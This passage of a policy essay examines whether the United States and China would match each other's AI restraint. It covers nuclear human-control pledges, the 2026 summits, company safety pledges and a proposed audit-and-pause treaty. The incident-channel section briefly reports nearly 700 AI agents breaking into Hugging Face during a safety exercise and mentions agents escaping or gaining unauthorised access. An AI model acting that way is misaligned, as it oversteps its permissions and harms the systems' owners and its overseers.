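Neither the United States nor China has capped its own AI training and invited the other to follow. The closest they have come to a first step and a reply is a pair of statements about nuclear weapons, made more than two years apart.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In the summer of 2022, the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that humans would control all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use their nuclear weapons. They asked for nothing in return. They also described the pledge as long-standing policy, so it required no change to any weapon or plan.

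China did not follow at first. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make similar statements. That September in Seoul, about 60 governments endorsed a document on military AI that repeated the promise. China sent representatives but did not endorse it. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

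The Western pledge alone probably did not produce the Lima statement, because China had gone 27 months without responding to it. Direct requests and a summit seem to have mattered more. In Lima, Xi could make the promise jointly with the American president, whereas in Seoul his government would have been adding its name to a text that Washington already supported. The earlier pledge may still have helped, since American diplomats were asking China only for what their own government had already promised.

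Neither side gave up much. China's leaders keep their warheads under tight central control and had shown no wish to let a machine launch them. The promise also could not be verified, so a hostile state could have made it too. The exchange therefore revealed little about how either side would respond to a cap on AI training.

The Lima statement also covers less than the 2022 pledge. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. His job was to inform the people who had the authority to launch. Under the 2022 wording, a human would have to do that job, but under the Lima wording, an AI system could do it as long as a human made the final decision.

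### How Washington read China's rules

China began regulating generative AI in 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they leave out most of what worries a military rival, including large training runs and internal deployment.

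The rules also require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". A government that wanted to control information would adopt them whether or not it feared losing control of AI, so American officials can learn little about Chinese intentions from them. More informative evidence comes from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment. He argued in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risks was spreading quickly among China's leading scientists and policy advisers.

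China has also made international proposals on AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for cooperation on safety but also objected to countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. In July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

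The US government treated these proposals mainly as bids for influence. Three days before Li's speech, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that directed American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Two months later, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international organisations. The American interpretation was understandable, because China was asking for easier access to technology and did not offer to restrict its own most advanced projects.

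Chinese observers were just as suspicious of American proposals. When Washington sought AI talks in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the request to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They cited China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks. A state that moves first faces the same difficulty, because a rival that believes it is winning may take an offer of restraint as proof that it is ahead.

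### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to a formal dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and Chinese officials confirmed this to the press the following week (South China Morning Post, 2026). It was to be the first such dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both used the term "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Washington stressed business deals, while Beijing stressed a doctrine for managing the relationship.

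Trade negotiators were to coordinate the AI talks. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was practical because the trade teams already met often, and the talks would probably concentrate on export controls and the governance of AI models. The arrangement could make a deal easier by letting the two sides exchange chips for safety measures. But it could also delay a measure that both wanted, because each side would have a reason to withhold its agreement until it got something in return.

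US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns four days before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). At the summit, the governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

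The incident channel is a simultaneous exchange in which neither government gave up any AI capability. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

American specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

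Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Either government could adopt such rules alone, and the reports would give it incidents to share through the channel. His other condition, that the two sides protect sensitive information, is harder to meet, since a description of how an agent escaped may also reveal how to break into the system it escaped from.

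In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American hopes for the next summit. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a wire report. He spoke of "balance and reciprocity" but warned against illusions about the countries' differences, and he did not offer to slow American AI development.

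Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the American administration. If so, they had reason to doubt that Trump could make his whole government keep to a bargain, even if they thought he was sincere.

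### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington, he said they would create some common safety mechanisms, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

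Bessent was more specific the same day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no AI system should carry out a major military action without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning the armed forces.

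| Subject | American officials | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| General limits on AI | Minimum guardrails, left undefined | Closer coordination against safety risks |
| Military AI | No major action without a human | Human control of AI in general |
| Tests before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not mentioned |
| Slower development | Not offered | Not offered |

Xi had said almost the same thing about human control in September, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), so his words in Shenzhen are weak evidence of a new promise. Bessent may have accurately reported something the presidents said in private, or he may have described a general remark as a commitment. In either case, the Chinese government has not published a promise to follow the rule.

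Officials would also have to agree on what keeping humans in charge of military AI means. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Volny.centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If a commander authorised an AI system to attack any of 200 targets over three days, a human would have been involved, but the system would still decide what to hit and when.

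Armies want AI partly for its speed, so it matters how much human control a promise requires. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions and act faster than their adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommended. A promise that allowed a single early approval would give up little speed. Requiring a considered human decision before each strike would give up much more, so that promise would be better evidence of restraint, but a rival would have no obvious way to check that it was being kept.

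Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin conceded that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that the United States and China might build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He considered AI much harder. By Kydd's logic, easy steps would build trust only if a hostile government might have refused them.

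### Objections to slowing down

American officials have given several reasons for refusing to slow down, and a Chinese promise to slow down too would address only one of them. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* that if the United States paused, China might not, and Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI. A reciprocal commitment that the United States could verify would remove this fear of being exploited.

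Bessent raised a different objection after Shenzhen. He argued that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. On this view, the United States should stay ahead even if China kept its promises, because an equal slowdown would leave existing Chinese models in use and might delay American defences.

Trump objects to outside control as well as to delay. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle AI, which he called almost completely good. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If preserving that leadership is his main reason, he would not respond to a first move by China with a cap, just as Reagan did not stop American nuclear tests when Gorbachev halted Soviet ones.

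The United States has not offered a slowdown for Chinese leaders to accept or refuse. Their stated complaint is about US restrictions on China. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. China's vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, had compared AI safety in January 2025 to a car's brakes, which let the driver accelerate with confidence. His comparison treats safety as a condition for fast development and gives little support to a long pause.

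China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A similar objection to limits on computing power also seems likely. If the United States had five times as many advanced chips as China and both froze their stocks, the freeze would preserve that ratio. China might demand to expand its stock first, which is the concession that American officials are least willing to make.

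American officials could in principle offer to relax export controls in return for Chinese limits on training. But Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they are allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. If they succeed, Washington will have less to offer. He believed the Chinese companies were probably many years behind, which would give Washington more time to negotiate but also a reason to delay.

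### Companies as a smaller test

AI companies began making safety pledges, and responding to each other's, before governments did. In the first important one, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave only an example of a possible trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that wanted to keep competing could dispute whether a rival was careful enough or close enough to AGI.

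Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 under which it would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul to set limits beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. The later companies may have been following Anthropic's example, or they may all have been responding to the British government, which had asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

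The companies later made these promises more dependent on what their competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore no longer requires a pause in a close race, when one would be most needed to reduce pressure on safety.

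In September 2026, Anthropic again moved first, this time with a much less demanding commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to adopt only the first proposal without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

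Both promises were to give evaluators access, and neither required a company to train more slowly. Evaluators might delay a release or learn commercial secrets, but the step was easy to copy. Because the companies had recently had alarming incidents, each could also expect some benefit to its reputation.

Even after a pledge to match, companies can still disagree about what counts as matching. One company could let evaluators watch training and publish their findings, while the other showed them only finished models and kept their reports private, and both could claim to have embedded evaluators. The simplest way to avoid this would be for the same organisation to work in both companies under the same contract, and to announce if either company withdrew its access.

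The companies can use that solution because they operate under one legal system. Courts will enforce their contracts, and Congress can impose the same rule on both if voluntary promises fail. A company that loses the race may lose its investors but does not risk invasion. States have no comparable court above them, and Washington and Beijing would find it much harder to agree on an evaluator they both trust.

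Unlike governments, rival companies could violate competition law by agreeing on how fast to develop their products, so they may need the government's permission first. An agreement between American companies also would not bind Chinese ones. When a pause became expensive, each American company could still object that pausing would let Chinese companies get ahead.

The success of a small pledge between companies is weak evidence that China would match an American restriction. The failure of a large pledge is more worrying, because if a company that took the dangers seriously would not promise to pause alone, even though it shared courts and a government with its rivals, a state that shares neither with its rivals will probably find that promise harder to make.

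### The argument over who should begin

Some politicians want the United States to act without waiting. After Shenzhen, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. An act of Congress would bind American developers first, so Ansari's pause would be a unilateral initiative unless it included a condition about China.

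Other advocates want a joint restriction. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged Washington and Beijing to begin talks while they were still the only AI superpowers. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. Katzke and Futerman, whose model of the race is described above, also favour cooperation. These advocates mostly argue that the danger is shared, which would give China its own reasons to accept a limit.

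The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, has published many papers questioning whether rivals reciprocate American restraint. Its scholars often cite Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They also stress Soviet and Russian violations of past agreements and the secrecy of China's nuclear build-up. Applied to AI, their argument is that China would use an American pause to catch up, and might sign a treaty to prolong the pause.

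Brown's claim is too sweeping, because Gorbachev announced cuts to Soviet tactical nuclear weapons eight days after Bush announced similar US cuts. But sceptics can reply that Gorbachev already wanted to withdraw those weapons, whereas China has made AI a national priority. They can also point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew while Moscow was signing a ban on such weapons.

The best answer to this is that a small first step, such as a reporting law or a brief halt at one site, would give China little to exploit. The sceptics' best response is that small steps may never lead to large ones. A rival can match steps that require little sacrifice for as long as doing so keeps the other side hopeful, and diplomacy in 2026 has so far produced only steps of that kind.

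Another dispute concerns the value of the American lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would give the United States time to slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage, while a lead of only a few months would not. This is a serious argument against an early pause, which could use up the lead before it was most needed.

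Supporters of restraint can accept the argument and still ask when the United States would use its lead. If officials also see the lead as a military asset, they will be reluctant to give it up at any stage, and Anthropic's change of policy shows how a pause can come to depend on a lead that may never seem large enough. A government could partly address this concern by stating in advance what evidence of danger would make it stop and how much of its lead it would then be willing to lose.

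Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion covered by VOA that the limited September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could currently agree on, because China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up. But he thought talks could build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, suggested discussing what each country could do within its own system to reduce the danger. Each could then take domestic steps without first negotiating mutual obligations.

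### A treaty that waits for danger

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten tried to make a treaty easier to accept. They reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a threshold of computing power above which a developer would need close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's management and its security against theft. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the auditors and could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable.

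Under this treaty, countries would accept the audits at once but would stop training only if the institutes found that a system was too risky. A matching pledge, by contrast, depends on what the rival does. The treaty could appeal to a government that doubts AI will become uncontrollable, because that government would think it would probably never have to stop. A more worried government would get a binding promise before an emergency arose.

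If the treaty took effect only once both the United States and China had joined, neither would have to go first. Both could start building the institutes and training the auditors beforehand, and that work would be useful even if the treaty failed.

Sceptics can object that the treaty postpones the hardest decision until cheating is most tempting. A system dangerous enough to trigger a pause may also be powerful enough to give its owner a military advantage, which would give each government a strong reason to dispute the auditors' findings. Supporters can reply that without a treaty, the two governments would face the same decision with no agreed threshold, no auditors and no habit of cooperation.

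Rival governments would also disagree about who could order a pause. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each had an 80% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and that their errors were independent. If both had to agree, they would pause 64% of dangerous projects and 1% of harmless ones. If either could order a pause alone, they would pause 96% of dangerous projects and 19% of harmless ones. A government afraid of losing control would prefer to let either institute act alone. A government that suspected its rival of using false alarms to catch up would insist that both agree, and could then block any pause by instructing its own institute to disagree.

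The national AI safety institutes are not ready for such a role either. China was not a founding member of their international network, which met in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A treaty would need to bring Chinese experts into the network and give all its members enough independence to report dangers their own governments would rather ignore.

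Britain, which is outside the rivalry between the United States and China, hopes to work towards an agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to adopt common AI standards in what he calls a "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. One person familiar with the plan called the approach close to a coalition of the willing. Beijing might accept a proposal from a third country more easily than an American one, as Zhao suggested about limits on anti-satellite tests. But Burnham would still need the approval of the United States and China. According to the report, he was expected to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move in Miami.
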